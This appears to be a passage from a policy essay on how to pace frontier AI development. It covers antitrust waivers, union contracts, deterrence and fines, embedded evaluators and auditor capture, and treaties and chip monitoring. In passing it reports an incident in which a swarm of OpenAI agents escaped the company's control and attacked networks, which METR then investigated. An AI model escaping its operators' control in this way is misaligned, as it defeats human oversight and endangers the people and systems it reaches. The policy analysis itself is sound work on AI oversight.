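Amodei had foreseen the problem, writing that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but wouldn't have to take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before beginning the work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

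An antitrust waiver limited to conversations would let labs compare dangerous test results without worry, but an agreement to slow down in response to those results would still be a restraint of trade. If the waiver were only a promise by federal officials not to sue, subscribers and the states could still sue. Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission publish guidance on when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. That would reassure a lab's lawyers somewhat, but it would not bind the courts.

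He thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to order developers to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold. Companies that obey the same law are not conspiring, even if they all stop on the same day. A statute would also bind labs that had refused to sign an agreement or were founded after it was signed, so they could not legally continue while others stopped.

A Californian scheme for raisins shows how an industry can vote for such a rule. In the 1930s the state let growers propose limits on the sale of their crop. If 65% of them voted in favour, and they owned at least 51% of the land, the state imposed the limits on everybody. The raisin programme of 1940 let each grower sell 30% of the crop freely and sent the rest to pools run by a committee. When a producer sued, the Supreme Court assumed in *Parker v. Brown* (1943) that the scheme would have been illegal as a private contract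 among growers, but held that the Sherman Act does not forbid a state to impose it.

This scheme is almost exactly mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon, and it served the growers at the expense of raisin buyers, who had no vote. Later court decisions have reduced the danger a little by requiring states to actively supervise such schemes. In 2015 North Carolina's dental board lost its protection from antitrust law after its members, most of them practising dentists, had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. A body of lab executives that sets safety standards under a state law would need officials who can overrule it. Congress could write similar supervision into a federal exemption.

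European law applies a somewhat different test, which allows competitors to make an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the agreement imposes only the restrictions needed to achieve it. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority applied this test to supermarkets, farmers and meat companies that planned to stop selling the worst-treated chickens. It estimated that the plan would cost consumers €1.46 per kilogram and that they valued the improvements at €0.82, so it concluded that the agreement was not allowed. Nobody has the figures to make the same comparison for the insurers.

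Chicken welfare improved more than the calculation suggested. When the authority looked again in 2020, it found that competing supermarkets had already gone beyond the standards in the plan. Amodei hopes for something like this among labs and calls it a "race to the top". In his November essay, he writes that Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. No law forbids a company to copy a good idea. But few customers can judge how carefully a lab tested a model, whereas shoppers can see a welfare label on a chicken. And although recruits can reward a lab for publishing its risk reports, they can't keep it from falling behind if it slows down.

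A statute looks distant for now. Duball reports that Congress is at an impasse, that Trump still opposes federal legislation, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers the proposals of an earlier House task force obsolete. Amodei nevertheless proposed legislation in November to cover risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the speed limit on self-improvement and pacing itself. He still rejects a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

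### Should the labs be trusted with an exemption?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but does not want him or the industry to set the pace. Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf thinks Amodei's worries come second to those ambitions. In his view, the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require everyone to do the testing it already does. Such a rule would make its rivals change their practices while requiring little of Anthropic.

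Labs do have a self-interest in the rules they suggest, but that does not settle whether the rules are good. A lab that spends more than its rivals on testing has reason to want them to match it, whether it tests out of conscience or for its reputation. A limit on speed, unlike a testing rule, would probably hurt the leading lab most. Legislators can partly guard against this self-interest by taking advice from people who have no stake in any lab, including on what to add to the rules a lab suggests.

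Karpf's stronger argument is against outside checks that rest on goodwill. Amodei compared the evaluators he wants inside every lab to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replies that supervisors are inside banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books until Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services.

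The comparison is a stronger objection to the Accord than to Amodei's plan. Under the Accord, each company chooses its own auditor, and no law specifies what the auditor must examine. Amodei asked governments from the start to require other labs to accept evaluators, so he and Karpf agree that outside evaluation should become mandatory. After Enron, Congress kept private auditors, but in 2002 it created a public board to inspect them and banned them from selling most other services to the companies they audit. This is a plausible model for AI auditors, and it would require a statute.

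Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse", and want a structure for safety talks that can serve until Washington provides real leadership. Altman's reply to Amodei partly supports them, because much safety work doesn't need an exemption. Two labs that share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour, or warn each other about a security hole, are not limiting what they sell. An agreement to slow down faces much greater legal difficulty, and the request is harder to dismiss there because Felstead, who has no product to protect, describes the same obstacle. He thinks the labs should not receive a general exemption, and that any mechanism should be narrow, with conditions that stop it from becoming cover for ordinary collusion.

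A waiver would also give power to the firms that negotiate the agreement. If four labs wrote a safety test that cost $50 million to run, it would take 0.5 percent of a $10 billion budget but half the budget of a start-up with $100 million. Even if the four labs chose an expensive test for good reasons, it could drive a competitor out of the market.

American law already has one model for limiting that power. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president sponsor agreements among competitors for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose, and officials attend the meetings and keep transcripts. In 2020 the government used the Act to let medical suppliers coordinate the distribution of masks and gloves. The Act is a poor fit for pacing, because Congress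 meant it to help industry supply more. But its safeguards would suit an AI waiver, with the addition of an expiry date and representation for smaller developers.

### When workers are at the table

Competing employers in the United States can and do lawfully limit AI through agreements with unions. The best-known is the contract that the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, won in 2023. The guild bargains with an alliance of studios that includes Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, which compete for the same viewers.

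In the spring of 2023 the guild proposed restrictions on AI. The studios refused and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology instead, which is close to what the six AI companies promised one another in the Accord. The writers went on strike on 2 May and stayed out for 148 days. The contract that ended the strike passed with 99% of the vote, 8,435 to 90. Its main terms on AI were these:

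- AI does not count as a writer, and nothing it produces counts as literary or source material under the contract.
- A studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.
- A studio may not require a writer to use AI writing software, though a writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees.
- The guild kept the right to argue that studios may not use writers' work to train AI.

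The rule on source material matters because a writer earns more for an original script than for a rewrite. Without it, a studio could have had software produce a bad first draft and hired a writer at the lower rate to replace nearly all of it. The rule requires the studio to pay that writer as the first writer, so software may still save the studio time but can't be used to lower the writer's fee or take away the credit. The contract also set minimum numbers of writers for many television series. A first season of 13 or more episodes normally needs at least six, unless one person writes the whole season. Rivals adopted this staffing rule together, and a rule of the same kind would keep checkers at the insurers.

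The studios would have risked an antitrust suit if they had agreed to the same restrictions privately among themselves. Congress declared in 1914 that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce", and it has since protected unions' ordinary activities from antitrust law. The courts extended protection to agreements between unions and employers about pay, hours and working conditions, including agreements with employers who bargain as a group. It would make little sense for labour law to encourage bargaining if antitrust law then punished the resulting agreements.

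The Supreme Court set one limit on this protection in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). A small coal company alleged that the union had agreed with the large mine owners to stop resisting mechanisation and to demand the same high wages from small mines, which could not afford the machines and would have to close. The Court ruled that a union loses its exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose terms on employers outside the group. A union and the leading labs could therefore not lawfully plan to use a labour contract against newcomers.

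It is hard to measure what the writers gained. By the guild's count, the number of television writing jobs fell by 42% between the 2022–23 season and the next. The strike accounted for some of that, and the studios were also ordering fewer series after years of heavy spending on streaming. The contract protected the pay and credit attached to a writing job, but it couldn't oblige a studio to make programmes. It also let studios use AI for many other purposes. It ran only until 1 May 2026, so the two sides had to negotiate over AI again within three years, which was probably an advantage because the technology changes so fast.

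A union of claims checkers could bargain for similar terms with all ten insurers. It might ask for a minimum number of checkers and a maximum number of files a day, and the checkers would notice a breach sooner than any inspector. The agreement would be lawful, and the union could enforce it by taking a breach to arbitration. Claimants would still have no part in the bargaining. A cap on files would help both claimants and checkers, but the checkers might also defend jobs that no longer prevented mistakes.

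The larger obstacle is that only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and most of those bargain with one employer at a time. An insurer whose checkers had a union would then be at a disadvantage against the nine others. In France, for example, the labour ministry can prevent this by extending an agreement to every employer in a sector, including those that never signed it, so firms cannot gain by staying out.

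Collective bargaining is a less promising route for the labs. The July statement shows that many of their employees want the option of a slower pace, and these employees know more about the work than any legislator. But American employers have to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, and generally not over which products to develop or how quickly. A union at OpenAI could strike over researchers' hours, but the company could lawfully refuse to discuss when it trains its next model. Amodei and the chief scientists who signed the statement with their staff would be on management's side in any negotiations.

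## Detecting and punishing breaches

Whether a limit on automation comes from a statute or a union contract, a firm that would rather race will obey it only if breaking it costs more than it earns. The American economist Gary Becker expressed this as a formula in 1968. If g is the gain from breaking a rule, p the chance of getting caught and F the penalty, someone who cares only about money obeys when p × F is greater than g.

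In the seven-firm example, a firm that breaks the 35% cap alone gains 0.045 per task-position, or 4.5% of its wage bill before automation. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine has to exceed 0.045 ÷ 0.25, or 18% of that wage bill, to deter the firm. If they catch nine in ten, it only has to exceed 5%. Becker saw that governments can save money by raising fines and employing fewer inspectors, since larger fines cost them almost nothing and inspectors cost a lot. Taken to the extreme, this policy would mean inspecting hardly any firms and ruining the few that were caught.

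Inspectors' mistakes are one reason not to go that far. If inspectors catch one cheat in four but also wrongly accuse one honest firm in twenty, cheating raises a firm's chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed 22.5% of the wage bill to deter it. Honest firms would then pay an average of about 1.1% of their wage bills a year in wrongful fines. They would still be better off on average than in the race, but a wrongly fined firm would lose more than a fifth of its wage bill.

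### How large the penalties are

Today's AI laws impose fines for breaches of other duties, but the amounts give a sense of scale. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to enforce these rules starts on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). If the same ceiling applied to the seven firms and wages were half their turnover, a cheat would gain 2.25% of turnover, so a 3% fine would deter it only if inspectors caught more than three cheats in four.

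California's penalties are much smaller. Under SB 53, which the state passed in September 2025, a large frontier developer pays at most $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code*. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum is less than 0.2% of its revenue. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million as the bill went through, according to a California Assembly analysis. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, given in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes risks of more than $1 billion in damage, a thousand times the maximum fine for one violation.

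An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied fines to the cost of the computing used to train the model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum fine at 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The developer of a model that took $1 billion of computing could have been fined up to $100 million, then up to $300 million.

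Suppose a lab with $20 billion in revenue could earn an extra $100 million by skipping tests it had promised and releasing a model a month early. The maximum European fine would be $600 million, which is enough to deter the lab if it thinks it has more than a one in six chance of getting caught. The Californian fine would not deter it even if detection were certain, unless a court counted a hundred separate violations. The lab may also lose customers and face lawsuits, but only if somebody finds out about the breach.

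### From report to appeal

Somebody has to report the facts, check them and decide whether they amount to a breach before a penalty can follow. The three main arrangements for frontier labs divide these jobs differently:

| Step | EU rules for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Serious incidents, and any documents the Commission requests | A published safety framework, and critical safety incidents | A roadmap for technical controls |
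| Who checks | The EU's AI Office, or experts it appoints | No assigned inspector | An auditor that each company hires |
| Who decides there was a breach | The Commission | A court, if the attorney general sues | The company's own board committee |
| What follows | Orders to fix the problem, and fines | Fines of up to $1 million | Nothing specified |
| Who hears appeals | The EU's Court of Justice | Higher state courts | Nobody |

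The EU has the most extensive powers to check compliance. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can commission independent evaluations of a model, which can include access to its source code. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the same maximum fine for withholding documents, misleading the Commission or denying access to a model as for breaking the main rules. Without that provision, the companies with the most to hide would have the most reason to refuse. The Commission both investigates and decides cases, which is quick but creates a risk that it will confirm its own suspicions. The Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine, so a company can get an independent hearing, but only after the Commission has decided.

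California relies on labs and the people who work at them to report failures, and labs have 15 days to report most incidents. Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the first American state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law.

### Records and informants

Firms can hide their automation from rivals much more easily than from a tax office. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out in *The AI Layoff Trap* that a government can demand payroll records and audit what firms buy. Suppose one of the seven firms employed 1,000 people before AI. It would have 650 at the cap and 350 if it raced, and an inspector could see that gap of 300 people in wage reports without visiting the firm. Staff numbers also fall when a firm loses customers or hires contractors, so the inspector needs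 the purchasing records too. A firm that had only lost business would not be spending more on AI.

These records reveal little about human oversight, because an insurer's payroll looks the same whether or not its checkers read the files. The checkers know whether they do, and could report breaches. If their reports raised the chance of detection from one in four to one in two, the fine needed to deter cheating would halve, from 18% of the wage bill to 9%.

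SB 53 protects informants at the labs. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), labs must notify employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents of their rights, post the notice at work and have those employees acknowledge it every year. A whistleblower is also entitled to a monthly update on the investigation, which makes it harder for a company to quietly drop a complaint. The law does not cover insurers' claims checkers, who would need a similar one. They may need protection more than lab employees do, because a checker known for informing has only nine other insurers to apply to.

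Some governments pay informants as well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them between 10% and 30% of what it collects in larger cases, much as Törbel let its official keep half of each fine. But rewards also attract false accusations, and some informants may wait for a breach to grow before they report it.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees', who could read a lab's own records. They would check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. He suggested organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, for this role.

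Bank supervisors, his precedent, have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their regulator can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers. An evaluator invited by a lab has none of these powers. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion" and is too small for the job.

In Becker's formula, embedded evaluators raise the probability of detection (p), perhaps by a great deal, but not the penalty (F). If F is zero, better detection deters nobody. F may not be quite zero, since a lab can lose customers and recruits over a bad report. SB 53 also prohibits large labs from breaking their own published frameworks, so a lab that wrote its promise to evaluators into its framework could not expel them without risking a fine, though only of $1 million.

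Supervisors don't always use their power to penalise. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, and the Fed's own review concluded that they had been too slow to force the bank to act.

Apart from Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, the arrangements made since September 2026 are closer to auditing than to bank supervision. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies in the Accord will each publish a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January. Their auditors have no stated deadline for finishing.

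The Accord also does not say who may be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define independence or address conflicts of interest, so a firm could audit controls it helped design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria, and accept outside review of their own work. Desai's company sells such audits and would gain from strict entry requirements, but the Accord does have these gaps.

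California has started to fill this gap. The trade publication CIO Dive reports that the governor signed two laws in September. One sets rules for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The first law takes effect on 1 January, and the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as voluntary. Neither law gives auditors the power to fine a lab, so for now penalties must come from elsewhere.

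### Graduated fines and checks beforehand

Villages with lasting commons often started with small fines and raised them for repeat offenders, which suits people who mostly mean to comply. It works less well for firms that weigh the fine against the profit from cheating. If the first fine is 9% of the wage bill and inspectors catch one cheat in four each year, a cheating firm can expect about four years of extra profit, worth 18% of the wage bill, before it is fined. After the fine, it is still 9% ahead and can stop cheating.

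A fine can also grow with the size of the breach. The first tasks that a firm automates beyond the cap are worth the most to it, 0.30 of a wage each, so if the chance of detection is one in four, deterring the breach takes a fine of 1.2 wages per excess task. A firm that automated 65% of its tasks would then owe 36% of its wage bill, twice the flat fine. Halving the fine per task, so that it reached only 18% of the wage bill at 65%, would leave firms at 50%, halfway between the cap and the level they reach in the race.

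Smaller penalties are still useful, because an inspector who must either ignore a late form or fine a company a fifth of its wage bill will ignore the form. It is probably better to distinguish mistakes from concealment. A firm that finds and reports its own breach could repay little more than it gained, while a firm that hid the same breach would pay the full penalty.

Even the largest fine works poorly against a harm that nobody can undo. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion could earn $5 billion by releasing a model with a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, four times the gain. But neither a fine nor liability can take more than the lab is worth, so the lab's expected penalty is at most 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. The release is still profitable in expectation, even if courts are certain to punish a disaster.

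Such steps need to be checked before they are taken. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which regulators must certify before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, a qualified outsider would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of the AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a release or reverse it. Blocking is more reliable, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but not one that the public has downloaded.

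Prior approval does harm when the regulator is too cautious. Amodei makes this complaint about medicines in the same essay, saying that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the approval process. Requiring approval for every software update would do more harm than good, but it suits a few large steps. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe automation as largely irreversible, so a fine may not bring back a team of checkers that has scattered. A rule for insurers might use a lighter version of prior approval, requiring 90 days' notice before an insurer cuts its checkers below a set number. An inspector could then test the software while the checkers were still there. American employers must already give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs.

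### Who watches the watchers

Hardin argued that a law cannot list every act that harms a commons, so legislators leave the details to administrators, whom he thought especially prone to corruption. He quoted the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who will guard the guards, and wrote that the great challenge was to invent "corrective feedbacks" to keep administrators honest, but he did not say what these would be.

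Money is the most obvious threat to evaluators' independence. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and an evaluator on the same pay will probably be paid by people who have invested in Anthropic. Evaluators also need expensive computing. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents' attack used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website. METR openly says that AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. This does not show that its findings were biased, but a lab can make the next investigation harder by giving less.

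An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to get more honest reports from auditors. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just inside the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, who published the results in 2013, worked with the regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them a fixed fee from a central pool and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories then polluted less. The labs could likewise pay into a common fund while a public body chose each lab's auditor. There are far fewer AI evaluators than pollution auditors, though, so there would be fewer to choose from at random.

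Evaluators can also be suspected of bias because of their beliefs. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can and has long funded work on AI risk. People who worry about AI are more likely to become evaluators, so a rule against such ties would exclude much of the available expertise. Publishing methods so that critics can repeat the tests would protect better against bias.

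Government inspectors bring a different danger, which is that politicians may interfere with their work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, which has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. METR's credits for a single investigation would use up 4% of the US centre's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its reports. Former officials say that the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to an office there. Some think this could bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear that politicians will soften its findings.

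Secrecy makes both kinds of capture harder to detect. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by early September. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process. There are good reasons to withhold some test results, such as how a model could help someone build a weapon, but those reasons don't apply to the rules of the test or to the fact that a company failed it.

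A government that can block a model could also use that power to punish a company that criticised it. Amodei would limit the power to the four risks, base each decision on an outside assessment, and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A court would need to hear a lab's appeal within weeks, since a lab that wins after a year has already fallen behind its competitors. The people a model might harm should also be able to challenge an approval, because a captured regulator is more likely to approve too much than too little.

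Inspection also intrudes on the privacy of people who have broken no rule. An inspector who samples an insurer's claims reads the claimants' medical records, and evaluators inside a lab may see staff's private messages. An insurer might also use the oversight rule to justify recording everything its checkers do at their desks. The law could require names to be removed from sampled files, forbid inspectors to pass records to the police or employers for other purposes, and set a date for deleting the records. It could also have inspectors judge a firm by how many planted mistakes its checkers catch as a group, without watching anyone work. Such limits may let a few more cheats escape. If they lowered the chance of detection from one in four to one in five, the fine would have to rise from 18% of the wage bill to 22.5%, which seems reasonable in return for protecting the privacy of claimants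 and staff.

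## Agreements between states with no authority above them

A country can fine the insurers it licenses, but not an insurer abroad. If a foreign insurer with no human checkers could sell cheaper policies online, customers would leave the ten insurers for it, and the race would continue beyond the inspectors' reach. A government can prevent this by forbidding unlicensed companies to sell to its residents, but it has no such defence against a frontier lab in another country. If American law slowed American labs while a Chinese lab carried on, Americans would still be exposed to the effects of whatever the Chinese lab built, including any accidents.

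Hobbes thought sovereigns always stand towards one another as people do when they have no government. In *Leviathan* he described kings with forts and guns along their borders and spies in their neighbours' countries, "in the state and posture of gladiators". He proposed no authority above them, because he thought rulers who stay armed keep their subjects at work and so spare them the misery of people who have no ruler.

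Kings who competed in arms needed smiths, farmers and soldiers, which gave their subjects some protection. That protection is weaker in a race to automate because states need fewer of these people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes this danger.

### Treaties without an enforcer

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines what countries can achieve by treaty when no third party can enforce it. Such a treaty lasts only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

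Suppose ten countries pollute the same sea. Each country's clean-up costs it 10 and is worth 4 to each of the ten. No country will act alone, since it would pay 10 for a benefit of 4. If all ten acted, each would pay 10 and get 40, a net gain of 30.

Suppose three of the countries sign a treaty and do whatever is best for the three together. They clean up, and each gets 12 for the 10 it gives up. None of them leaves, because the other two would then get only 8 each and stop cleaning up, and the leaver would lose its gain of 2. A fourth country already gets 12 without cleaning up. If it joined, it would get 16 but give up 10, leaving it with 6, so it stays out and the treaty never grows.

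The treaty attracts more members when each clean-up is worth less, because it then takes more countries to make cleaning up worthwhile:

| Value of one clean-up to each country | Countries in the treaty | Total gain with the treaty | Total gain if all ten cleaned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 90 | 300 |
| 2.2 | 5 | 60 | 120 |
| 1.2 | 9 | 18 | 20 |

A treaty with many signatures may achieve little. The same pattern appears in Barrett's model, in which countries choose how much to clean up, and he concluded that treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

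Countries that deal with each other for decades might punish a cheat by polluting again, but they would hurt themselves by doing so, and the cheat could propose that everybody forgive and start afresh. When Barrett allowed only threats that the punishers would still want to carry out, he found that treaties among many countries gained little.

AI is a more promising case in one respect, because most of the leading labs are in the United States and China. Suppose only those two can build the systems that a treaty would limit, and that a country that holds back loses 10 but provides a benefit of 6 to each country, including itself. If both hold back, each gets 12 and loses 10, for a net gain of 2. Neither can leave the agreement and free ride, because the other would stop holding back too. But a country that cheated in secret would get 6 from the other's restraint and lose nothing, so the agreement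 depends on each being able to see what the other is doing.

### Penalties for staying out

One successful treaty on a shared resource is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members banned trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and later in products that contained them, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. The treaty took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's use, had ratified it. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

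The example of the ten countries shows why the trade ban and the ratification threshold worked together. Suppose again that each clean-up is worth 4, and that every treaty member imposes a penalty of 1 on each outsider. With three members, an outsider loses 3 in penalties, which is less than the 6 it would lose by joining, so it stays out. With seven members, it would lose 7 by staying out, so it joins, and so do the remaining outsiders. The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and no country incurs it if all ten join.

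The Montreal Protocol also benefited from the substitutes that chemical companies found at a modest cost, and the American government estimated that cutting CFCs would be worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did it. China and India held out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay for poorer ones to switch.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, applied the idea to climate change, where cutting emissions costs much more. He divided the world into 15 regions and modelled clubs whose members all charge at least an agreed price for carbon and put a uniform tariff on imports from outsiders. Without the tariff, only clubs that cut emissions very little were stable. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2% brought in nearly every region. Higher carbon prices needed higher tariffs, and at $100 a ton the club struggled to recruit members even with a 10% tariff,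 the highest he tried.

A small tariff is a fairly believable threat, because the countries that charge it collect money. Harsher penalties hurt the countries that impose them, and Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may be neither credible nor legitimate. He preferred to break the climate problem into linked agreements, each covering one gas.

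### Four levels of agreement on AI

Amodei's plan for AI is also in pieces. He had not always thought that agreement was possible. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, points out that in January he still considered a slowdown impossible, because autocracies would continue if democracies held back. By September he was asking democratic governments to try for an agreement with authoritarian ones. He described four levels of agreement, from the easiest to the hardest:

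1. a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons;
2. tests of every powerful model before release, perhaps by a global standards body, for risks such as cyberattacks;
3. a speed limit on recursive self-improvement;
4. pacing of AI development as a whole.

The order roughly follows how much a government could gain by cheating. No government gains much by letting chatbots tell strangers how to spread a disease, so most would keep the ban if others did. A government that secretly broke the speed limit might get far ahead, and the work would happen in a lab where nobody else could see it.

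In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei argues that both sides would give up relatively little strategic advantage if the speed limit slowed them from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could count. Satellites could not see how many warheads each missile carried, so both countries fitted more, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads in the following decade. A limit on AI might likewise lead countries to compete in whatever inspectors cannot count. The two superpowers were also roughly equal by then, whereas a country that is behind in AI may see a limit on the pace of development as a way to keep it behind.

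Later in September, the two governments took a smaller step. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that economic officials had already discussed early warnings of potential threats.

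The channel sets no limits, but it could prevent a dangerous mistake. If a swarm like the one that escaped OpenAI's control attacked Chinese networks, China might take it for a deliberate attack unless American officials could quickly explain what had happened. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, did not expect a treaty but had urged both sides to go further and start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. The IFP, another American think tank, wanted the dialogue to produce joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance.

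### Human control over weapons

Governments have been negotiating about human oversight of weapons for much longer. In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country could verify the other's promise, but the promise was easy to make because no leader wants to hand that decision to software.

Ordinary weapons that find and attack targets by themselves are the harder case. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The talks reached a decisive point in Geneva in November 2026. Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while big arms producers, including the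 United States, Russia and Israel, opposed them. All 128 members of the treaty had to agree.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the drafts weakened. At the start of the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the proposal was for members to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

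Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the meeting, called this a significant achievement after so many years of talks. It does keep the talks going, but the result is much like what Buchanan and Tullock expected from unanimity. Russia had to offer nothing in return for its vote, because it could get what it wanted by waiting.

Løvold thinks that governments which want rules will now have to make them elsewhere. After the same convention produced weak rules on landmines in 1996, governments that wanted a complete ban negotiated one in 1997 without the countries that refused. Most of the world joined, and the trade in mines shrank greatly, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared an invasion by Russia, which was not bound by the ban. A ban on autonomous weapons might fail in the same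 way, and a drone that chooses its own targets probably gives an army more of an advantage than a mine does.

### Counting chips

A limit on AI development would need a way for rivals to check on one another. In November 2025, a group of American researchers published the full text of a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until it can be done safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing used to train a model. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, and would require monitoring of runs above 10^22.

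The proposed agreement would regulate computing because chips are easier to track than ideas. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so monitors could record each one as it leaves. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a registered data centre, where monitors could check how they were used. If one country suspected another of hiding chips, it could ask for an inspection.

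An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would take two years at full speed to reach the limit. A hidden store of 1,000 would reach it in 12 days. Training a model at a hundred times the limit, closer to the leading models of 2025, would take more than three years with 1,000 chips, or four months with 10,000. With their cooling, 10,000 chips draw around 14 megawatts, enough for more than 10,000 American homes. Inspectors could therefore miss a few small stores without much harm, provided they found the large ones within weeks.

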